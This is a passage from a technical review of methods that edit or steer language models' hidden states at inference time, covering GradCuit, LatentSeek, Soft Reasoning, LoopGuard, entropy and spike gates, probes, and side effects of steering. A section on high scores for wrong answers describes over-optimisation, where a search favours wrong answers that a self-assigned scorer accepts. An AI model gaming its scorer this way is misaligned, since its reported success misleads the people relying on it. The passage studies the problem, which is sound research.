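Yu and colleagues argue that LatentSeek's states receive a poor signal because each one learns only about its own token. Their method, GradCuit, adds the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the question. It then adjusts the hidden states of that sentence halfway up the stack of layers. Every later token can attend to these vectors in the remaining layers, so the gradient for each vector adds up its effect on the whole solution:

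```
LatentSeek:  R · ∇ log p(x_i | z_i)
GradCuit:    R · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_t | x_<t, z)
```

Suppose a solution goes wrong at its 90th token. In LatentSeek, the update to the fifth state depends only on the fifth token, whereas in GradCuit the update to each vector depends on that vector's influence on every token, including the 90th.

The signal still doesn't identify the mistake. GradCuit scores a solution 0 if the model accepts its own final answer and −1 if it doesn't, and the search stops at 0. Every update therefore uses a score of −1, which lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution, including any correct steps.

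Yu and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. This table gives GradCuit's gains, in percentage points, with boxed answers. "Plain" means chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step.

| Model | GPQA, over plain | GPQA, over LatentSeek | GSM8K, over plain | GSM8K, over LatentSeek | MATH-500, over plain | MATH-500, over LatentSeek |
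|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | −5.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and one question on GPQA-Diamond changes accuracy by half a percentage point. The comparison also depends on step size. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the table lists 53.6% for GradCuit and 47.6% for LatentSeek. Across the seven step sizes tested for each method, LatentSeek's accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%, so the table uses its worst result. GradCuit's average lead across those step sizes was 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 in the table.

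Some of the largest gains with JSON answers are probably due to the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B's baseline accuracy on MATH-500 was 73.0% with boxed answers but 43.4% with JSON. GradCuit raised the JSON accuracy by 25 points to 68.6%, still below the boxed baseline. A majority vote among five ordinary samples reached 68.4%.

That vote was also the strongest competitor overall. Averaged over all models, benchmarks and formats, plain prompting scored 57.9%, LatentSeek 60.8%, the vote 62.1% and GradCuit 64.5%.

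### Random steps and extra samples

If the search direction matters, a guided search should beat random changes given the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule. Li and colleagues compared LatentSeek with random noise, but added the noise only once, with no scoring or retries. Accuracy on GSM8K with boxed answers was about 72% with noise, 73.4% for ordinary solutions, and 83.3% with LatentSeek. This comparison can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of more attempts.

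Yu and colleagues came closer. They replaced each gradient step with a step in a random direction and kept everything else, including the model's check on its own answer. Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks with boxed answers, accuracy was:

- 60.5% with plain prompting
- 62.0% with the extra sentence but no search
- 64.2% with random steps
- 66.6% with gradient steps

The gradient therefore accounts for at most 2.4 of the 6.1 points gained. On the three models used to compare the methods directly, random steps scored 60.6% and LatentSeek scored 60.3%.

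Even the 2.4 points may not come from the direction alone, because the random steps were much shorter. Each had a total length of 0.001, whereas Adam's first step changes every component by about 0.001. In Llama-3.2-3B, the extra sentence has roughly a dozen vectors of 3,072 components each, which makes Adam's first step nearly 200 times as long. The researchers did not test random steps of matching length, which might do better or worse.

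The comparison with extra sampling is also incomplete. GradCuit generated 2.4 solutions per question on average, compared with five for the vote. But unlike the vote, it also has to check each answer, which can take up to 8,192 tokens, and compute a gradient for each update. The researchers do not report total tokens or running time. They also sampled the five solutions at temperature 1.0 without tuning it.

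### Soft Reasoning

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches over a single vector, the embedding that represents the answer's first token as an input to the model. The method adds Gaussian noise to this embedding. The model then always picks the most likely next token, so each noisy vector leads to exactly one answer. After five random trials, the method uses Bayesian optimisation to choose new vectors.

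Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, which gives every untried point a predicted score μ and an uncertainty s. Points near a successful trial get a high prediction, and points far from every trial get a large uncertainty. The next trial goes to the point with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, f*:

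EI = (μ − f*) Φ(u) + s φ(u), with u = (μ − f*) / s

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal. If the best score so far is 1, a point with a prediction of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. For a point with a prediction of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the expected improvement is 0.042, so the method tries the second point despite its lower prediction.

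The method works poorly with thousands of dimensions, so the researchers search in a random 50-dimensional slice of the embedding space. On GSM8K without worked examples, 65% of searches ended at the first iteration and 95% by the second, which leaves the statistical model few trials to learn from. The researchers compared several rules for choosing the next point, but not random choice, so it is unclear how much the optimisation improves on adding random noise alone.

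The score has two parts. For the first, the model reads all the candidate answers and writes its own solution, and each candidate that matches it gets one point. The second is the sum of the log-probabilities of the candidate's tokens, which favours fluent text. Zhu and colleagues say that the second part only breaks ties in the first. With the formula as written, this holds only if the candidates' log-probability sums differ by less than one, and for answers of a hundred tokens or more, the difference could easily be larger.

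On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.4% with Soft Reasoning, compared with 73.6% for the best majority vote among five samples. With worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 84.3% and 81.1%. Soft Reasoning took 23 minutes and voting took 26 to 27, so the comparison is fair in terms of time.

The model's judgement of correctness contributes little to this gain. Removing that part of the score lowered accuracy by 3 points or less in 23 of 24 tests. On GSM8K without worked examples, the search still reached 76.8% using only the probability of the text. Changing how the model judges its answers had little effect either. On a harder version of GSM8K, four methods of judging were right about individual answers between 41% and 78% of the time, but final accuracy stayed between 26.5% and 28.2%.

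For some questions, the search generates a right answer but returns a wrong one. On GSM8K without worked examples, at least one candidate was right for 91.8% of questions, 12.4 points above the final accuracy. The gap was 26.5 points on StrategyQA, but its questions are yes-or-no, so any search that produces both answers includes the right one.

### Keeping the edited state close to normal ones

A search can also follow the slope of a score directly if the score is a smooth function of the hidden state. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, do this for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions and often answer without showing any steps. They trained a classifier f to distinguish hidden states in step-by-step solutions from those in direct answers. When the classifier's output for a new token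 is below 0.5, the method adjusts the hidden state h to increase

log f(h) − λ · ½‖h − h₀‖²

where h₀ is the original state. The second term penalises distance from h₀, and λ sets its strength. Each step also adds some random noise, and the search stops once f reaches 0.9, or after 200 steps.

The penalty is there because the classifier was trained only on states from ordinary text. Far from those states, its output can be high even when the model's later layers produce nonsense. Without noise, the penalized search settles where the gradient of log f equals λ(h − h₀), so a larger λ keeps the state closer to its starting point h₀.

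In the experiments, λ = 0.01 worked best. This penalty is very weak, since at the starting step size of 0.1 each step undoes only about a thousandth of the distance travelled. The researchers also report that text quality dropped significantly when λ rose above 0.01, although a stronger pull towards the original state should protect it. The evidence that an edit needs some limit is clearer for the fixed steering vector they tested for comparison. Making it too strong reduced accuracy below that of the unedited model and badly damaged the text.

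The method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 11.3% to 18.2%, while the best of five other steering methods reached 16.8%. The average answer grew from 16 to 68 tokens, which suggests the model was writing out more steps. But optimisation adds about 0.33 seconds for a token that normally takes 0.04 seconds. Wang and colleagues did not test whether extra samples, or a prompt with worked examples, would have done as well with the same amount of computation.

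### High scores for wrong answers

All of these methods stop at, or return, an answer with a high score, so their accuracy depends on how often wrong answers score highly. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose also that the scorer accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. If the search stops at the first accepted answer, the probability that this answer is right is

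pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 66%. Allowing more attempts makes the search more likely to end with an accepted answer, but doesn't raise the 66%. On a harder question with p = 0.05, the figure is 19%. Only a scorer that never accepts a wrong answer avoids the limit.

LatentSeek's results on GSM8K follow this pattern. With the model's own score, accuracy rose quickly over the first few updates and then levelled off, while with the perfect scorer it kept rising. Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the score, which was correct for about 83% of the attempts they checked. Even that figure overstates how good the scorer is when most answers are right. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the score was correct for about 89.8% of attempts, but accepting every one of the model's ordinary solutions would have been correct about 91.8% of the time.

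GradCuit's published averages show how often the model must have accepted its own wrong answers. A search that ends without an accepted answer uses all ten updates. On GPQA-Diamond, the average was 2.11 updates per question, so at most 21.1% of searches can have ended that way. Since 61.0% of the final answers were wrong, the model must have accepted a wrong answer on at least 39.9% of the questions. The same calculation for all three benchmarks, with boxed answers and averaged over the five models, gives:

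| Benchmark | Final accuracy | Average updates | Searches that ended without acceptance, at most | Wrong answers accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.0% | 2.11 | 21.1% | 39.9% |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 1.40 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.8% | 0.83 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

So more than half of the answers the models accepted on GPQA-Diamond must have been wrong. A self-assigned score is least reliable on hard questions, where a search would be most useful. In the same experiments, using this check to choose among five ordinary samples scored 60.1% across all benchmarks and formats, 2 points below a simple vote.

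The formula assumes that b stays constant during the search. Optimisation could increase b by favouring the kinds of wrong answer that the scorer tends to accept, a problem known as over-optimisation. The risk is highest for a method like Wang and colleagues', which follows the gradient of the classifier itself. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) also optimises a graded score, the model's confidence in its own predictions. It adds random noise to a set of vectors and uses the outcomes to move them towards higher confidence, though a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

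Li and colleagues found one clear case in which a higher score did not mean higher accuracy. When they replaced the model's own score with that of a separate reward model trained to judge mathematics, accuracy on GSM8K with JSON answers fell below that of ordinary solutions for two of the five models. For Qwen2-7B, it fell from 65.2% to 61.2%.

Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they varied the classifier score at which the search stops. Raising this score from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 13.6% to 18.2%. Raising it further to 0.99 added only 0.2 points, or about three questions, and made the text slightly less natural by both of their measures. The classifier detects step-by-step writing, and once the model writes in steps, a higher score does little to make those steps correct.

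Giving the search more freedom can also hurt. When Zhu and colleagues optimised the first 20 tokens instead of just the first, accuracy on GSM8K without worked examples fell from 79.4% to 52.2%, about the same as a single ordinary solution. The search could have over-optimised the score, or the larger disturbance could have damaged the answers. Checking whether scores rose as accuracy fell could distinguish the two, but the researchers report only accuracy.

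## Detecting a failing attempt and intervening only then

LatentSeek and GradCuit leave an answer alone once the model accepts it, so their stopping rules also work as gates. A gate can matter more than the perturbation it controls. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a perturbation corrects 30% of the wrong answers it is applied to but makes 20% of the right ones wrong. Perturbing every question corrects 60 answers and makes 160 wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If a gate applies the same perturbation to only 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, it corrects 54 answers and makes 8 wrong, so accuracy rises to 84.6%.

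In this example, intervening helps only if the gate opens at least 2.7 times as often for a wrong answer as for a right one (160/60). The required ratio rises as the model improves, and would be 12.7 if the model had answered 950 questions correctly.

The net gain also depends on which wrong answers the gate selects. If most are on questions the model cannot solve, the perturbation might rescue only 4% of the 180, or about 7, which is fewer than the 8 regressions.

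In recursive reasoners, researchers can use the halting score to decide whether to intervene. Ordinary language models have no such score, so they look for signs of failure while the model is still writing.

### Persistent repetition

A reply that repeats itself for hundreds of tokens has plainly failed, and a program can detect this as it happens. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a gate that intervenes only when this happens. They argue that loops persist partly because of the key-value cache. Once attention concentrates on a repeated passage, each repetition adds nearly identical keys and values, which keep attention there.

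LoopGuard checks a window of the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its length.
- The likeliest next token has had a probability above 0.9 for six steps in a row.

The trigger fires when at least two of these hold and a further test confirms that the repetition persists. The trigger is off for the first 64 tokens and for 32 tokens after each intervention.

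LoopGuard intervenes by pruning the cache rather than editing a hidden state. It deletes the keys and values of the repeated passage, but keeps those of the first 32 tokens and a sparse sample of the rest. The model then continues from the remaining cache. If the loop soon returns, the next intervention keeps less of the recent text.

Xu and colleagues tested two models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, on prompts they designed to cause loops. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of runs looped, depending on the model and prompt type, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard.

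They also compared triggers, which gives direct evidence that the gate matters. Pruning the cache throughout the run left 79.8% of runs looping, despite an average of 12.5 interventions per run. More than half of those interventions came before the text had clearly begun to repeat. A trigger that used only the streak of high probabilities left 35.4% of runs looping, and the full trigger left 1.3%. Even the full trigger averaged 4.8 interventions per run, so a single pruning rarely ends a loop permanently.

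These figures measure whether the repetition stopped, not whether the model went on to do its task. A run counted as looping only if it used nearly all of its 2,500 tokens and fell below the same limits on variety and compression that the trigger uses. The method was compared with other ways of managing the cache, but not with sampling at a positive temperature, which reduces looping in reasoning models. Every run chose the most likely token at each step.

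To check for side effects, the researchers tested LoopGuard on ordinary questions that require combining facts from several documents. It scored 53.6 on a measure of overlap with the reference answer, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. They suggest that pruning removed distracting context. But answers to such questions are usually a few words long, and the trigger can't fire in the first 64 tokens, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

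### Uncertainty about the next token

Most wrong answers do not loop, so a more general gate needs a different signal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More: Improving LLM Reasoning with Minimal Test-Time Intervention*, use the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when they are equally likely. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore open the gate when the two tokens are equally likely, but not when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

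The researchers chose this signal after comparing right and wrong answers to AIME24 math problems. Total entropy was higher for wrong answers, and a small share of tokens accounted for most of the difference. However, total entropy also grows with answer length, so part of the difference may come from wrong answers being longer.

When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the method temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text and computes a second set of next-token probabilities, q. It then discards the added words and scores each token as

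1.5 log p − 0.5 log q

where p is the token's usual probability. This favours tokens that the added words make less likely. Suppose token A has a usual probability of 0.5 and token B has 0.4, but with the added words they have 0.7 and 0.1. After rescaling so that the two sum to one, A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.65, so the model now prefers B. The method changes the scores of the next token and makes no direct edit to a hidden state.

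The table shows average scores on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The model always took the highest-scoring token, and the threshold was 0.5:

| Model | No guidance | Guidance at every token | Guidance at uncertain tokens | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8% | 67.7% | 68.5% | 14.8% |
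| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | 79.4% | 82.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3% | 82.5% | 85.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 31.2% |

For all five models, guiding only the uncertain tokens worked better than guiding every token. For the largest model, guiding every token made results worse, while guiding only the uncertain ones gave a small gain. The version that guided every token also used a separate cache for the second set of probabilities, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

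Some of the gain comes from avoiding repetition. With guidance, DeepSeek-R1-7B's score on GPQA-Diamond's science questions rose from 29.3% to 51.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that without guidance, the model was highly repetitive when it always chose the most likely token. In another study, what appears to be the same model scored 47.5% on these questions with ordinary sampling and no intervention, so sampling alone may give most of the improvement.

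A fairer test therefore uses sampling for both versions. On AIME24, over eight runs at a temperature of 0.6, guidance raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 73.8% to 78.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 79.6% to 84.6%, or 11 and 12 more correct answers out of 240. The 78.3% came from applying guidance only where entropy was above 1.5. Applying it only where entropy was 1.5 or lower reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 71.7%. This supports using entropy to decide when to intervene, although the best threshold for the same model in the table was 0.5.

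### Jumps between hidden states

Hidden states might show trouble before it appears in the text. In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026), Lee, Kim and Lee propose a trigger based on how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next. Their method, STARS (Spike-Triggered Adaptive Reasoning Steering), works at a single layer:

1. Divide the distance between the current token's hidden state and the previous token's by the length of the previous one.
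2. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, compare the latest change in the hidden state with the change before it. A cosine similarity below −0.2 counts as a reversal.
3. Compare the state at each reversal with the states stored at earlier reversals. A cosine above 0.9 counts as a loop.
4. Insert a sentence into the model's reasoning. For a loop, it begins "Wait. This line of thinking is looping." For any other reversal, it begins "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning."

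STARS thus reads hidden states but acts by inserting text.

The threshold in step 2 is the median ratio plus a multiple of the typical deviation from it. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold and layer separately for each model, using problems held out from the tests. The threshold was 1.51 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at layer 13 and 2.25 for Qwen3-4B at layer 2. Two states of equal length differ by 1.41 times that length when they are at right angles, and by twice that length when they point in opposite directions. A state can therefore pass the Qwen3-4B threshold only if it is at least 25% longer than the one before. Layer 2 is close to the input, so a jump there may depend largely on which two tokens are next to each other.

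A jump does not by itself indicate an error. The researchers labelled 151 jumps by hand and judged 73% to be routine, such as the start of a calculation, and 27% to involve self-doubt or repetition. The size of the jump did not distinguish the two groups. The test for a reversal is meant to distinguish them, but unrelated states can also trigger it. If three successive states were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the two changes would be about −0.5, which counts as a reversal.

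Across three models and six benchmarks, average accuracy was higher with STARS in 16 of the 18 combinations, the same in one and lower in one. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 54.6% on ConditionedMath, a set of 52 problems with an unusual condition added. Over five runs, that is 17 more correct answers out of 260. Responses also became 14% shorter on average. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 47.8%.

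Other tests suggest the inserted words matter more than the diagnosis. Swapping the two sentences, so that each appeared in the wrong situation, lowered accuracy on ConditionedMath by only 0.8 points. The researchers did not report inserting the same sentences at random or regular times, so it is unclear how much the jump signal contributes. A short warning in the prompt that the problem contained an unusual condition raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 56.5% to 67.7%, compared with 58.9% with STARS. The same warning did not help the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

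The results also depend on the gate's two cosine thresholds. The researchers tried nine combinations with this DeepSeek model on ConditionedMath and AIME24, and they used the best one for both. On AIME24, six of the nine scored below the unmodified model's 53.3%, and the chosen one scored 55.3%. Both benchmarks are also among the tests, so the researchers relied on the tests' reference answers to choose the thresholds.

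STARS also does nothing if the model makes its mistake without a large jump. In one such case, a problem's formula for the milk left in a leaking bucket did not match the stated starting amount. The model therefore substituted its own formula, and no jump triggered an intervention before the answer.

### What trained probes add

A more direct way to look for failure is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict, for example, whether the final answer will be right. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models solving hard mathematics problems.

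They first sorted the wrong solutions by what might have saved them. They restarted the model several times from various points in each solution and measured how often it reached the right answer. If its success rate never rose above 10%, even from the start, they called the failure a capability gap. If success stayed possible at every point, it was a near miss. In the remaining cases, success was possible only until some step, the point of no return. Capability gaps were the most common type, and restarting or perturbing is unlikely to help with them. A gate that detects every wrong answer would therefore still trigger many interventions with little chance of success.

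Subhnil and colleagues measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe for final correctness reached 0.81 with both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.77 with the larger. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would count.

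An AUROC of 0.81 is too low for the gate in the opening example, which would need about 0.98 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At 0.81, a gate that opens for 90% of wrong answers also opens for about 52% of right ones, giving 54 rescues and 83 regressions. A gate that opens for only 5% of right answers catches 34% of wrong ones, giving about 21 rescues and 8 regressions. The text classifier, at 0.77, would give about 16 rescues with the same 8 regressions, so reading the hidden states adds about four rescues per 1,000 questions in this example.

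Overall accuracy also doesn't show which failures a probe detects. With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe failed to detect 47% of near misses, but 81% of solutions with a point of no return and a similar share of capability gaps. This pattern might suit a gate that only triggers another attempt, since near misses are the failures most likely to benefit from one. But a second probe, trained differently on the same layers' hidden states, ranked near misses and solutions with a point of no return in the opposite order, so the pattern depends on the probe's training as well as the model.

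Locating the point of no return would allow an intervention just before it. The researchers trained a probe to find this point, which usually comes about 70% of the way through a solution. They compared the probe with a rule that ignores the content and always picks a step at the same relative position. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the actual point. On 2,289 solutions by the smaller model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a different type of probe, which did worse than the rule in all five runs.

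Subhnil and colleagues think imprecise labels may be the main reason, because each estimate of the success rate came from only 4 to 16 attempts. Hidden states may therefore contain more information about the location of the point of no return than these probes found. Restarting the model from different steps locates that point more reliably, but counting the successes requires knowing the right answer.

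One probe used a sparse encoding of the model's internal computation to distinguish capability gaps from solutions with a point of no return. It beat its text-only competitors by at least the preset margin, but only for the larger model. Because it applies only to finished solutions already known to be wrong, it could help a gate skip hopeless questions only after something else had detected the error.

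### Can the same direction correct the error?

With a probe based on a single direction, the obvious intervention is to push the hidden state towards the side associated with right answers. A method called inference-time intervention did this with some success on questions about common misconceptions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tried it on code written by diffusion language models. These models start from a partly masked text and fill it in over several passes, so a probe could detect a failing attempt while the program can still change.

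The direction was the difference between the average hidden state of programs that passed their tests and that of programs that failed. In all six models, it distinguished passing from failing attempts at the same problem better than chance. For DiffuCoder-7B, its AUROC was 0.84 on 19 problems, and the model's own next-token uncertainty did almost exactly as well.

The researchers then added this direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states as it wrote new programs, and compared the results with those for ten random directions of the same length:

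| Intervention | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions, average | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Pushing towards failing did more damage than a random push, so the direction is somehow related to what the model writes. But pushing towards passing also did harm. In a second experiment with 30 problems, the model solved 15 unmodified, 14 when pushed towards passing, and 5 when pushed towards failing. When the push towards passing was limited to positions that were still masked, the model solved 15, the same as with no push.

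One reason may be that a pass-or-fail label covers many unrelated errors. One program might need "<=" in place of "<", while another might need a different algorithm, and the average difference between passing and failing programs need not point towards either fix. A single direction may work better for common misconceptions, because the same tendency to repeat popular falsehoods can cause many of the errors.

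Alternatively, the direction may reflect the results of a successful computation without controlling it. Random noise made the probe less accurate but had little effect on the share of programs that passed, which fits this explanation. Miglani and colleagues also cite work on hallucinations in ordinary language models that found the same gap between detecting errors and correcting them.

### Confidence and backtracking

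An intervention could instead make the model reconsider its answer and leave the correction to the model. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied this in three models with 32 billion parameters. These models often propose an answer, write something like "Wait", and check it again, but in 84% to 89% of runs they never proposed a different answer.

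After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction. Finding this direction requires no reference answers, although the researchers used accuracy to choose how strongly to apply it. Adding the direction made the model more likely to stop, and subtracting it made the model more likely to reconsider. When they continued runs from a proposal in the middle of the reasoning, adding the direction shortened the rest of the run by about 1,300 tokens on average, and subtracting it lengthened the rest by about 2,500.

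To see whether reconsidering helped, they looked at questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They continued four times from each selected proposal, with and without steering. Added up over the three models, the results were:

| Steering | Wrong proposals that ended right, of 744 continuations | Right proposals that ended wrong, of 652 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 58 |
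| Lower confidence | 136 | 73 |
| Higher confidence | 97 | 45 |

Compared with no steering, lowering confidence recovered 15 more right answers and lost 15 more. Raising it prevented 13 losses but also 24 recoveries. The 744 continuations start from only 186 proposals, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The unsteered row shows how often answers change when the model just continues with new random samples. Without this comparison, all 136 recoveries would seem to be caused by steering.

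The timing of the intervention also matters. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence slightly from the first token, the models wrote 8% to 20% less, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When the researchers waited until the model had written 5,000 tokens, it wrote only 3% to 10% less, and accuracy changed by −0.7 to +0.4 points. They suggest that raising confidence early discourages backtracking at steps where it would have helped.

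A perfect gate, which lowered confidence only after wrong proposals, would have avoided the losses but gained only the 15 extra recoveries, or 2% of those continuations. The intervention itself limits the gain here, because it makes the model check again without giving it a better way to find the error.

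## Unintended changes in behaviour

The confidence direction changed both how much the models wrote and how often they were right. Side effects like this are common because a hidden state carries information about the whole reply, not only the answer an experimenter wants to change. An edit that corrects an answer can also make the text less fluent or the model more willing to help with a harmful request, and counting rescues and regressions would miss both effects.

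Unintended changes in behaviour are a problem specific to language models. A recursive puzzle solver outputs only a grid, so the worst an edit can do is turn a right grid into a wrong one. For language models, most of the evidence comes from sustained steering, in which experimenters add a chosen direction to the hidden states at every token. Much less of it concerns brief random noise, and findings about one may not hold for the other.

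### How an edit reaches other behaviour

Suppose some other behaviour depends on how far the hidden state h extends along a direction r of length 1. That distance is the dot product r · h. If an experimenter adds a steering vector αd, where d also has length 1, the distance becomes

r · (h + αd) = r · h + α(r · d)

Adding α times a unit vector d to a hidden state also shifts the state along r, the unit direction associated with another behaviour, by α times the cosine between r and d. With α = 10 and a cosine of 0.2, the shift is 2. Only a vector at right angles to r avoids this shift, and directions learned from text often overlap. For example, thorough replies tend to be long, so a vector that separates thorough replies from careless ones will probably also affect length.

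A random direction overlaps far less with any particular r. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the same push of length 10 changes the distance by about 0.16. This is a reason to expect both milder side effects and smaller benefits from random noise than from a steering vector of the same length. The calculation covers only the edited layer, and later layers can shrink, enlarge or redirect the change.

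Edits also affect later tokens, both through the key-value cache and through the words the model has already written. A small change to the opening words can change the whole reply, even if the experimenter stops editing after the first sentence.

### States that no prompt produces

Turner and colleagues conjectured that direct edits can produce hidden states that text does not. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. "Non-surjective" here means that some possible hidden states at a given layer do not come from any prompt. They proved that, with probability 1, no prompt gives exactly the same hidden state as steering does.

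The proof uses the fact that a model has a limited vocabulary and context length, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. The states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting a state in an arbitrary direction will almost certainly give one that no prompt produces. In the same way, adding a random real number to a whole number almost never gives another whole number.

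Experimenters, however, compute a steering vector from the model's own activations rather than choosing it arbitrarily, so the proof has to rule out a systematic coincidence between steered and ordinary states. It treats the distance between a steered state and an ordinary one as a function of the model's weights. Under the assumptions below, this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. One example of weights for which the two states differ rules out the first possibility.

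The result depends on these assumptions:

- The activation functions inside the network are smooth, like GELU or tanh.
- Training starts from random weights, drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The steering vector is either random or the difference between two averages, each over at least two prompts.

A specially constructed vector could make a steered state match an ordinary one at a single position, but Mishra and colleagues proved that the two runs would then almost surely differ at the next position.

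The theorems cover only exact matches. Even a shift of one billionth leads to a state that no prompt produces, so an edit is not harmful just because it leads to an unreachable state. How close the nearest reachable state is remains unknown. The theorems also do not cover quantisation (rounding a model's numbers to save memory), although the researchers' tests on one quantised model gave similar results.

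Their experiments, on three models with up to about a billion parameters, used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states, one token at a time. It recovered every prompt from the ordinary states, but with steered states it failed to match even the first token. The ordinary states closest to the steered ones usually belonged to the original prompt. Steering had therefore moved the model away from its usual states without bringing it near those of another prompt.

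Prompting an unedited model never tests the exact hidden states that an edit creates, no matter how many prompts are tried, so an edited model needs to be tested with the edit switched on. A user who can only type prompts may also be unable to produce a behaviour that appears under steering.

### Weighing the effect against the side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of controlling a model, tested on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. (This is not the group that used next-token entropy as a gate.) Nineteen of the methods edit hidden states, two add an instruction to the prompt, and two fine-tune the weights.

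The task was to make the model express a given concept while answering unrelated instructions. There were 500 concepts, and another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. The researchers then measured eleven possible side effects by comparing the model with and without the intervention:

- **Language quality:** fluency.
- **Capabilities:** relevance to the instruction, obedience to precise formatting instructions, language understanding, general knowledge, and easy mathematics.
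- **Safety and reliability:** compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, two measures of social bias, and the ability to tell truths from common misconceptions.

Three further metrics measured how well the effect carried over to prompts in other languages and how much it depended on the number and choice of training examples.

The researchers combined the side effects by expressing each as a share of its metric's full range and averaging the shares. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their full range.

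Some methods that edit hidden states expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method, in which a language model writes a short instruction for each concept. But every method that did so also had larger side effects. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the edit. The table shows some results for the smaller model on English prompts. All three scores run from 0 to 2.

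| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (learned direction, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean (difference between two averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

DiffMean, the closest of these methods to an ordinary steering vector, had a third of the prompt's effect and lost more than twice as much relevance. Methods that learn their edit through training generally did better, which suggests that how experimenters find a direction matters a great deal.

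Side effects also depend on the prompts used to measure them, so a test on familiar prompts can understate the damage. Switching from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish left most methods about as effective at expressing the concept. But relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell further for 9.

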